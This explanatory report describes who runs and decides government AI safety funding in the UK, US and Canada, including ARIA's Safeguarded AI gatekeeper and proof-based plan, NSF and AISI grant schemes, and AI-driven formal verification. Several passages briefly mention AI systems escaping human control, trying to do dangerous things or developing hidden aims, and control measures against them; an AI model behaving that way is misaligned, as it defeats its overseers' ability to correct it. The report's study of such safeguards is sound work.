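# Who runs government funding for AI safety research

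## The posts, who has held them and how they decide

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. One branch is alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as intended. Another is systemic safety, which means protecting the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI, such as hospitals and financial markets, rather than making the model itself safe. AI companies do much of this research. Governments in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and India also pay outside researchers to do it, and a few officials and seconded academics decide what that money is for.

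A public funder can offer money but, unlike a regulator, cannot give a company orders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, funds research and also tests models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A laboratory's own safety team has access to its models but answers to the company's managers. A private foundation pays outsiders, as a government does, but its trustees spend private money and don't have to account for it to a parliament.

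Some government programmes combine public and private money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set up its safety programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in partnership with two philanthropic bodies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The backers listed on the site of the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, alongside British, Canadian and Australian public bodies. Some companies therefore help to pay for research that concerns their own systems.

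### Four ways of choosing projects

At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one person, the programme director, makes most of the decisions about a research programme, setting its goals and choosing or steering its projects. DARPA, the US defence research agency, calls the same job "program manager". At the NSF, a "program director" has a different job, managing peer review.

In one part of Safeguarded AI, ARIA's AI safety programme, the director chooses which proposals to recommend for funding. Staff first screen proposals for national security risks and conflicts of interest. The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, then read the full proposals. The reviewers give scores, but nobody adds them up, and no reviewer can advance or reject an applicant. The director proposes a whole portfolio, defends it at a selection meeting and may change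 it there. ARIA's chief executive approves the final list. If the director has a conflict of interest, a colleague leads the evaluation instead.

The director can also end projects they started, and the UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), the policy statement behind the agency, promised managers the means to do so quickly and move the money elsewhere. Ministers do not choose projects, though the government gave the Secretary of State the power to halt work that threatens national security. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), between the agency and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, makes the chief executive responsible to Parliament for the spending and liable to questioning by the Public Accounts Committee. ARIA must publish the names of most recipients, but it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have no legal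 right to ask why it rejected other applicants.

Outside reviewers carry more weight at the NSF, where program directors collect expert reviews and recommend awards. Since 15 December 2025 the minimum number of outside reviews has been two instead of three, and panel meetings have been optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. That leaves more to the program director's judgement. The National Science Board, which governs the NSF, calls in *NSB Merit Review Changing Landscape* (2026) for program directors to have more power over decisions and over the make-up of their portfolios. A division director must still concur and the Chief Science Officer must sign, according to a passage on conference grants in the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*. The power to end a grant belongs to the agency, which answers to Congress.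 A witness told British MPs that managers at the ARPA agencies have far more discretion over projects and teams than staff at a traditional funder such as the NSF, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2021).

AISI divides the work of choosing grants between its own staff and outside experts. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that its first grant scheme drew over 300 applications, which more than 150 external reviewers cut to 82. A panel under Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed the 82, and AISI picked the final 20. In the later Challenge Fund, according to the institute's *Grants* page, AISI staff are involved earlier. Shortlisted applicants work with an AISI "research sponsor" to refine their full applications before the funding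 decision. This probably improves the proposals, but it also means that AISI's staff help shape the applications AISI then judges.

AISI is part of a ministry, DSIT, which pays for its grants. DSIT's standard agreement for the Alignment Project provides for monthly reviews of each grant and for payment only after the researchers have done the work. It also shortens the notice for ending a grant when the recipient is not at fault, from three months to 30 working days. An AISI research lead manages the grant day to day. These terms apply only to projects that DSIT funds. Other members of the coalition may use their own agreements, so who can stop an Alignment Project grant depends on who funds it.

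The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity with federal and provincial support, runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, not the US body with the same initials). Two named co-directors provide scientific leadership and a council advises CIFAR on delivery (Brooks, 2025, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*). Because the council only advises, CIFAR remains responsible for each grant and presumably has the power to end it. Eight of the council's eleven members, counting the co-directors, held posts at Canada's three national AI institutes, whose researchers are obvious candidates for the grants. The field is small enough that such overlaps cross borders. One council member, Reihaneh Rabbany, also co-leads a project that won one of AISI's 20 systemic safety grants. India's scheme, IndiaAI, also works through a committee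 under named heads, who changed in 2026.

### The ARPA model and its deadline

The ARPA model is a way of funding research in which one expert with a fixed term designs a programme and can start, redirect or stop its projects. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. When the UK government planned its own version, ARIA, in 2021, with £800 million committed, it illustrated the job with a fictional engineer who wants to build a flying personal transport device. Within weeks of applying, she gets £50,000 to develop a proposal over three months. If the proposal succeeds, ARIA hires her and gives her £20 million over five years. Each of these decisions needs approval from both her technical director and the chief executive, but otherwise she can start and stop projects at will. The government accepted that most programmes might fail.

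In *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who held the job, wrote that a new programme manager's main task is to get a programme approved as fast as possible. Many prepare with a list of questions left by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. These include what the manager is trying to do, in words free of jargon, who cares, what it will cost, and what the halfway and final "exams" are. The manager then has thirty minutes to pitch the idea to the agency's leaders and another thirty to answer their questions. After approval, the manager writes the call for proposals and judges the entries with a committee of government experts. The manager then follows the work through site visits and progress reports, partly to find approaches that no longer deserve support.

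These posts are time-limited, and DARPA managers' badges show an expiry date. Fisher gave the maximum stay at DARPA as six years, while the agency's *Program Managers* page puts the usual stay at under five. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes a three-year appointment with a possible two more.

ARIA argues that the deadline makes directors cut what is not working and put more into what is. "A fixed term is an invitation to be bold," Fisher told the agency. In her 2021 essay she had also argued that fixed terms stop anyone from staying long enough to build an empire and keep bringing in people with new ideas. These arguments come from people who run such agencies or used to, and do not compare fixed-term directors with permanent ones. A deadline might equally tempt directors towards work that will show results within three years.

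Long research can also lose its leader partway through. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, a book on the agency's methods, discusses how DARPA can make long-term progress when its programmes last only three to five years. It cites William B. Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta, who answer that DARPA runs "multigenerational programs", in which promising first results lead to further work. ARIA says its programmes are "designed to outlive their founders", and gives the example of Safeguarded AI, which Nora Ammann took over from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, in 2026. Ammann had helped to run the programme from the start, so the example doesn't show how a programme would fare under a newcomer.

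Fisher's own career is a better test. DARPA's *Kathleen Fisher* page confirms that she was a program manager from 2011 to 2014, when she created HACMS, an $80 million programme to build software that resists hacking. It used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, with a computer checking each step. She managed HACMS for only the first half of its four and a half years. By her account, the programme culminated in 2017, when a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, tried to disrupt a Boeing helicopter in flight. The attackers already controlled one part of its mission computer but could not break out of it. ARIA's announcement of her appointment dated the flight to 2014 and said she had "started and led" HACMS. If her own date is right, the programme's best-known success came about three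 years after she left. This gives some support to ARIA's reply, but it is a single case, and one that people remember because it worked.

Fisher went back to Tufts University, where she chaired the computer science department from 2016 to 2021. She returned to DARPA in October 2021 as deputy director of its Information Innovation Office and became the office's director in May 2022. There she oversaw more than 50 programmes worth $500 million. SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher* page also lists a post as a director of the Cybersecurity Initiative at RAND, a US research institute. She became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, succeeding Ilan Gur.

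The appointment matters for AI safety because the chief executive approves every project selection, and Safeguarded AI is based on the method Fisher is known for. Each ARIA director argues for a programme's aim and method in a public document called the programme thesis. Under Safeguarded AI's original plan, researchers would write a safety specification, an exact statement of what a system must never do, or may do only with a stated small probability. A "gatekeeper", itself an AI system, would then let another AI act only within limits proved safe.

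### Posts, budgets and dates

The schemes differ greatly in size. ARIA as a whole received at least £1 billion in the UK's June 2025 Spending Review, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) had £66 million a year in mid-2026, according to its *About* page. The Alignment Project started with £15 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), and went on to award over £27 million to more than 60 projects. DARPA runs SABER, a programme for attacking military AI to find its weaknesses. Its manager is Nathaniel Bastian, an army colonel, according to DARPA's *Nathaniel Bastian* page.

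In the table, "no total" means that the official page used for that row doesn't give a total, though the scheme may still have a budget. Dates in the last column are those of the latest official information. The section on national needs covers IndiaAI's leaders and funding.

| Scheme and funder | Budget | Named leads | How projects get chosen | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, ARIA (UK) | £59m | David Dalrymple, for almost three years; Nora Ammann since the handover, which ARIA reported in April 2026 | Director proposes, chief executive approves | Running; £22m for eight cybersecurity projects (November 2026) |
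| SABER, DARPA (US) | No total | Nathaniel Bastian, at DARPA since August 2023 | Manager selects with a panel of government experts | Bastian still listed as a program manager (December 2026) |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF (US) | No total | Four program directors as contacts, without dates: Jie Yang, Anindya Banerjee, David Corman, Pavithra Prabhakar | Peer review | Archived |
| Alignment Project, AI Security Institute and partners (UK-led) | Over £27m awarded | No lead published on the project's site | AISI sponsors help applicants; a selection board weighs the results | Closed; a similar round unlikely in 2026 (August 2026) |
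| Challenge Fund, AI Security Institute (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 a project; no total | No lead published on the grants page | Two stages, the second with an AISI sponsor | Opened March 2025; still on the grants page (May 2026) |
| Systemic Safety Grants, AI Security Institute (UK) | Up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects | No lead published; Siân John chaired the panel | External reviewers, then a panel, then AISI | Closed to applicants; projects under way (May 2026) |
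| CAISI Research Program, CIFAR (Canada) | No total | Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, from December 2024 | Co-directors lead, council advises CIFAR | First grants announced June 2025 |

The third column does not always name the person who decides. The date given for Bastian is the month he joined DARPA, not the month he took charge of SABER. The NSF programme has four contacts, and nothing indicates which of them had the final say. The difference between the people named and the people who decide is greatest at AISI, where announcements tend to feature ministers or the institute's most senior figures. When Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) carried tributes from the Prime Minister and the AI minister. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the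 institute's directors at the end of November and signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as such. An applicant can find out who runs AISI, but its grants page does not identify the official in charge of any fund.

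## Funding proof of safety at ARIA and the NSF

Developers mostly check the safety of AI models by testing them. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to a model and measure how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the most dangerous answers they can. David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, described the limits of both methods in the programme thesis that ARIA first published in February 2024. Testers who find a failure know the model has a problem, but if they find none, they still know little about how it would answer questions they didn't ask. Users can also build a model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, and there are far too many such programs to test.

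Dalrymple wanted stronger evidence, in the form of a proof that the probability of serious harm stays below a stated limit across a family of plausible situations, including ones no tester has thought of. He wrote that very little AI research had this aim because most people thought such guarantees were impossible or would take too long to be worthwhile. This neglect is probably the best argument for using public money, since a company racing to release its next model has little reason to spend years on a method its competitors consider impractical.

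### Dalrymple's original plan

The £59 million programme was meant to develop a way of working with five steps:

1. People and AI systems write a mathematical model of the part of the world where an AI will act. Teams of humans audit the model, because everything later depends on it.
2. They write a safety specification in the terms of that model. It might limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.
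3. An AI system proposes a controller, meaning a program that will make the decisions, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A checker accepts or rejects the proof. If it rejects the proof, it returns an error or a counterexample and the AI tries again.
5. The gatekeeper lets the controller act only within the proved limits. Monitoring software looks for signs that the world no longer matches the model, and a more cautious backup controller takes over when a safety check fails.

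People can check a proof written by an AI without having to trust the AI. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and the program that does the checking can be simple enough for people to verify.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection. The first would build the modelling language and the checker, to answer people who think nobody can write down exactly what safety means in the real world. The second, machine learning, would train controllers, to answer the claim that a provably safe AI could never compete with an ordinary one. The third, applications, would put a controller to work in a real organisation, to answer sceptics who doubted that anyone would use it.

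Dalrymple also had a political aim. He used a simple game theory model in which the leading AI powers decide whether to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proven limits. He assumed that people currently expect this approach to take 30 years of research and to yield 3% of the profit from unconstrained AI. With those expectations, no power has a reason to agree. If a successful programme changed them to 13 years and 6%, it would become rational for each power to agree as long as the others did too. These numbers were assumptions, and Dalrymple called the argument aspirational.

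### An illustration: keeping a power grid stable

Dalrymple suggested balancing an electricity grid as one use. The example below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented except for the British grid's normal frequency of 50 hertz (Hz).

Suppose the specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, with at most a one in a million chance of failure in any hour. Someone has to choose that limit, which allows an almost 1% chance of failure over the 8,760 hours in a year.

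In a simple model, when a power station fails, the grid's frequency falls at 50 × L ÷ 2E hertz per second, where L is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machinery, in gigawatt-seconds. If E is 150 and a station supplying 1.5 gigawatts fails, the frequency drops by 0.25 Hz each second. An AI proposes a controller that uses batteries to replace any lost power after 1.5 seconds. By then the frequency has fallen by 0.375 Hz to 49.625 Hz, which is within the limits.

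If two such stations failed together, the frequency would fall twice as fast and reach 49.25 Hz, which is too low. The proof therefore depends on how likely a double failure is. Suppose the model contains two stations, each with a one in 2,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and treats the failures as independent. The chance that both fail in the same hour is then one in four million, which is within the limit, so the checker accepts the proof.

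Now suppose the stations share a power line, and there is a one in 10,000 chance each hour that lightning will disconnect both. The real risk is then at least 100 times the proven limit, even though every step of the proof is correct, because the modellers left out the shared line. The specification could also be wrong. If it mentions only frequency, a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a hospital to keep the frequency steady.

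A real grid has too many possible states to work through like this, so researchers look for compact proofs called certificates. One type uses a supermartingale. The AI searches for a function V that assigns each state of the grid a number of at least zero. V must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any state its expected next value must be no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no greater than V's starting value. If V starts at 0.000001, the one in a million limit holds. Finding V may take an enormous amount of computation, but the checker only has to confirm that V has these properties. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists a project on such certificates, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham.

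### How the programme changed

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, became the programme's scientific director in August 2024. He had already written a paper with Dalrymple and others on the general approach, which they called "Guaranteed Safe AI". According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), he would advise on the whole programme but concentrate on machine learning and applications. ARIA later cancelled the machine learning area and redirected the applications area.

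The applications work started small. By April 2025 ARIA had chosen nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning, and Dalrymple planned to give it to a single British institution with very strict security. He expected successful work to reduce accidents but also make AI easier to misuse, so the institution would have kept much of its research secret. ARIA called off the competition in November 2025, shortly before the application deadline.

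Dalrymple gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the programme needed without ARIA's help, and that ARIA would probably have selected no team. He had not realised that he could stop so late. When he mentioned his doubts to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive, on a call. The episode shows that an ARPA-style agency can change direction quickly, and that applicants can lose a competition because the funder no longer wants the work.

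ARIA then cancelled the planned second call for physical applications, such as energy grids and supply chains, but let the existing projects finish. Dalrymple's team had hoped to show that people could get much of the benefit of powerful AI through a restricted service with safety guarantees. That plan assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, and ARIA said it cancelled the call because events had proved this assumption wrong. A gatekeeper can restrain the AI behind it, but not a model that anyone can download and run without one.

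Ammann had taken over as director by the end of April 2026, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor. In the new thesis ARIA published in May, Ammann moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. She wrote that an international consensus on gatekeepers in time to matter had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient. AI agents were producing software much faster than people could check it, so she proposed having other AI agents prove that the software was correct, using open-source tools built for large numbers of agents working in parallel. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

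The first large use of these tools is in cybersecurity. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA offered £20 million for three to six teams that would build and verify important software, and for one red team to attack the results. The work runs in eight-week cycles. The builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, the red team has a week to try to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. By November the plan had grown to eight projects worth £22 million. Some deal with containing AI agents, and others with the code on millions of Android devices. In its ARIA funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect described quarterly rounds for further teams, with decisions from the autumn round due on 30 November. It warned that ARIA might make no awards in some rounds.

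### What the two directors wanted

Dalrymple started from the danger of AI systems escaping human control, and he wanted to convince the world that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. Ammann is more concerned with attackers who use AI to find holes in software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), her letter inviting applications, compared the problem to the millennium bug, which caused little damage because thousands of teams fixed their systems beforehand. She wanted teams to protect critical infrastructure and asked for a convincing plan to get each verified product into use. She argued that patching is not enough because AI helps attackers and defenders find bugs about equally well, but defenders also need time to install each fix.

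The new director was only part of the reason for the change. Dalrymple had proposed a formally verified firewall in November 2025 as the likely first demonstration, and Ammann kept Dalrymple's long-term interest in energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems. The clearest difference is in what would count as success. Dalrymple needed governments and companies to agree on how to deploy AI, whereas one verified component can protect its users even if nobody else adopts the method.

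Ammann's version still depends on alignment to some extent. She lists as open questions how much unreliable AI agents can speed up the work and whether the leading models will remain steerable up to 2030. An untrustworthy AI cannot get a false proof past a sound checker, but it can waste effort or help write a misleading specification.

### The NSF's broader test

The US National Science Foundation also funded work on safety guarantees, but it accepted more kinds of evidence. Its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems required researchers to state precisely a system's end-to-end safety properties, which must hold for the whole system in operation and not just for the part that learns from data. Researchers had to support any claim of safety with rigorous evidence, which could be a mathematical proof or an analysis backed by experiments. The NSF accepted that proving a learned component safe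 for every possible input might be impossible, and it also welcomed methods for monitoring systems in use and examining how models work internally.

The NSF and its philanthropic partners made their first awards in 2023, totalling $10.9 million, less than a fifth of the budget for Safeguarded AI. None of the four NSF program directors had Dalrymple's freedom to design a single plan and commit the budget to it. Because the NSF programme funded separate grants, it depended less on one person's forecast of AI progress, but it was also less likely to produce a complete working system of the kind Dalrymple had in mind.

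### Can anyone specify the real world?

Critics of the approach doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for a proof to mean much. In a 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols in a model, and that the physical world is too complicated to describe or measure precisely enough. The lightning strike in the grid example is a small case of this problem. It is hard to see what a complete model would contain for an AI that talks to millions of people.

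Dalrymple's partial answer was to begin with systems that scientists already understand, where the difficulty lies in the number of parts. A model could use ranges where nobody knows the exact probabilities, and monitoring could detect when reality departed from the model. He also planned to compare the results with those of existing controllers, to see whether an imperfect guarantee was still an improvement. This is a reasonable case for trying the method on a power grid, but a much weaker one for using it to control a general-purpose AI, because the approach works best where the world is already well understood.

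Software is easier to prove safe because programs run on machines whose behaviour people can describe exactly, at least in principle, and a remote attacker can only send them data. ARIA argues that if a defender specifies everything a program may do and proves that it does nothing else, such an attacker will have no flaws to find. The main obstacle has been the amount of work required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

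In the autumn of 2026, AI removed much of that obstacle. SiliconANGLE reported that an Anthropic model had written a machine-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take several years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had taken a few weeks to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and find bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

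A larger result came in November, when *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind verified the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a checker accepted. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. A reviewer therefore has far less to read than the agents wrote, but a mistake in the trusted lines could still undermine the guarantee.

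These proofs show that AI can do the laborious part of formal verification on software that people use. They support Dalrymple's forecast that this ability would arrive without his £18 million, and Ammann's decision to apply it to cybersecurity. But each guarantee has limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the Anthropic proofs cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. Within those limits, the libraries will not crash or misuse memory, but they could still contain other bugs.

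The difficulty has therefore moved to deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Ammann makes much the same point in her letter. ARIA warns in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete or overlook a real line of attack, so it pays for a red team even though the builders must supply proofs. ARIA also leaves out attacks that rely on deceiving people, badly configured systems or compromised suppliers. It estimates that the attacks proofs could stop account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

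The autumn's software results don't show that a neural network can run a power grid within a proven probability of failure, or that a gatekeeper can keep a general-purpose AI safe. They leave Dickson's objection to the original plan largely unanswered, and ARIA has cancelled the two competitions that would have tested it most directly.

Their success may also make it harder for Ammann to justify the programme. ARIA is supposed to fund things that would be unlikely to happen without it, and two of the richest AI companies are now verifying important software themselves. Public money could still pay for open tools, independent attempts to find flaws in the results, and verified products for water companies or hospitals that no AI company has chosen to help. The case for public funding would be stronger for physical systems, which are harder to model and where AI companies have shown fewer results.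 Ammann has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

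## Funding many approaches at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI spreads its grants over many approaches, whereas Safeguarded AI has always had one plan at a time. Nobody knows which approaches will work, so a funder that backs only one will probably back the wrong one. At the end of November 2026, the institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

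Funding different kinds of projects matters as much as funding many of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 60 projects has a 2% chance of producing a method that works. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is still only 2%. The best reason for a government to pay economists and mathematicians who have never worked on AI is that they are less likely to share the field's assumptions.

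Geoffrey Irving, AISI's research director and then its chief scientist, came to agree with much of this view while he worked there. He had been at OpenAI and Google Brain, and he left DeepMind to start at AISI in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he recalled thinking that he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He had believed that most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have the newest models and the most computing power, but he wrote that this "was a bad take."

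Irving still thinks some research, such as work that needs full access to the inner workings of the most advanced models, is easier to do in a company. But people who work there can easily decide that this is the research that matters. He argued that this belief, combined with shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink", leads the companies to try a fairly narrow range of strategies. Independent groups could try the others. He also saw advantages in doing the work inside government. Within days of his arrival, officials wanted his help with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies.

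Irving had seen both sides, but he had an interest in the conclusion because he was about to found an independent research organisation when he wrote this. OpenAI largely agrees with him, though it might be expected to defend company research. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the leading laboratories have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research. OpenAI wanted outsiders to do work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

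### Systemic Safety Grants

AISI's first grants went to systemic safety. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers offered up to £8.5 million and named Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield to lead the scheme, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Avin was joining on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Summerfield, a research director at AISI, hoped for "a huge body of ideas" about how to adapt infrastructure to AI.

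The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had mostly studied how models could be misused or cause accidents, but its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) argued that the danger also depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model. UK-based researchers from any field could apply. AISI planned about 20 exploratory grants and said it would invite bids for more substantial projects later.

Applications opened that October with £4 million for the first phase, as Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both part of the national research funder UK Research and Innovation, were partners. Grants were capped at £200,000, so the money could cover 20 projects at the maximum, which is the number AISI chose.

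The rules show how systemic safety differs from alignment. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), a guide for applicants, used AI-generated misinformation as an example. AISI would fund a project that helped people trust legitimate content even though AI output was often unreliable, but not one to make a model's answers more factual.

The guide also raised the problem of relying too heavily on AI. If every hospital in a region used one model to decide which patients to see first, an alignment researcher would ask whether the model ranks patients as the doctors intend. A systemic safety researcher would ask whether staff could cope if the model went offline in every hospital at once, which could happen even if it ranked patients perfectly. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* drew a similar distinction for cyberattacks. AISI's model tests measure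 how much help an AI can give an attacker, while systemic safety researchers look for weak points in the infrastructure and ways to protect it.

A hospital or a bank can act on a systemic safety finding itself, but many alignment findings are useful only if a company that trains models adopts them. Systemic safety is also the more immediate concern. AISI asked applicants for systemic safety funding to think about the next two to five years and was less interested in very advanced abilities that might take much longer to arrive.

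It is unclear how long Avin and Summerfield ran the scheme. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, made the public statements when applications opened. It is also unclear what happened to the larger second phase. The AI Security Institute's grants page, still in use in May 2026, did not mention another round.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened its £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, less than three weeks after it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* stressed national security and the misuse of AI. The maximum grant was again £200,000, but universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. Grants could also fund work on the models themselves, such as safeguards against misuse or ways for people to monitor an AI that acts on its own. The fund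 still covered work to protect energy grids, hospitals and financial markets.

AISI aimed to shortlist applicants to its Challenge Fund within two to four weeks, give them about two weeks with a research sponsor, and decide within four weeks of receiving the full application. The fund received over a hundred applications in its first three months, according to AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. AISI changed the process after applicants asked for it to be clearer and faster.

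Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, listed 1 August 2025 as the closing date. AISI does not seem to have published a list of winners or named an official in charge. It said it would favour work that would not happen without its money, but outsiders cannot check whether it did unless they can see who won.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, offered up to £1 million per project and accepted companies as well as universities and non-profits. AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave researchers two options. They could look for ways to stop an AI from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, which is known as control, or for ways to design an AI that would not try. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI welcomed people who had never thought about either problem. The criteria were relevance, feasibility,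 originality, practical use, and whether the team could deliver the work with the money it requested.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and in February 2026 announced grants to 60 of them, averaging about £450,000 each. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, compared with more than half of those shortlisted, so the first sift was the most important stage. AISI's timetable allowed one week between the application deadline and the results of that sift. Reviewers in a hurry may find it easier to recognise a good proposal in a familiar style than one from a field new to AI, which is a risk for a fund that wants newcomers.

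One of the winners, LawZero, is a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio that is building a system called Scientist AI. The system tracks the source and reliability of information on the web, which should help it separate fact from opinion. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it develops hidden aims. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and AISI did not explain in its announcement how it dealt with that overlap.

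The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. Part of their project models how an AI's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time. Another part concerns a designer's ability to make an AI forget something, which an employer cannot do with a human worker. This ability may offer a new way to influence what the AI does.

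At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Existing optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and investigate whether researchers can use this predictability to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

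If Scientist AI turns out to be impractical, that will have little bearing on whether the new optimiser works. The argument for a portfolio depends on projects being independent in this way, and judging by these three, AISI found some that are.

### New directors and a missing second round

AISI has had three directors, none of whom came to the job from alignment research. Oliver Ilott, the first, left in autumn 2025 to become interim director general for AI at DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont wanted the institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security". Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and start-up founder who had helped set up AISI, took over in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives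 to top team* reported that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ.

The AI Security Institute's job advertisement from June 2026, *Director AISI*, split the leadership between a director, who runs policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer of equal rank, who sets scientific direction. The chief research officer probably has more influence than de Zoete over what the grants are for. It has also become harder to tell which ministry oversees AISI. UKTN described DSIT as "now scrapped" in August, but the web page with de Zoete and Burnikell's letter of 30 November still placed AISI within DSIT.

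The people most involved in the Alignment Project left AISI in 2026. Irving announced in May that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, though he would continue to advise AISI. In June he co-founded Sequent, a non-profit later renamed Resolution, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. More of the team joined them. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn.

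AISI does not appear to have named anyone to run the Alignment Project since then. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the project as "led by" its advisory board, but the board's members work at universities, companies and other research groups, so someone at AISI must do the daily work.

That announcement also promised a second round in summer 2026. By August no round had opened, and the AI Security Institute had changed the project's website to say that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The site gave no reason. Losing much of the team that ran the first round may have contributed. A funder that spreads its grants to guard against choosing the wrong method can still depend on a few people who know how to run the fund. A shortage of money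 or a change of priorities under the new leadership could also have played a part.

### Company money in a public fund

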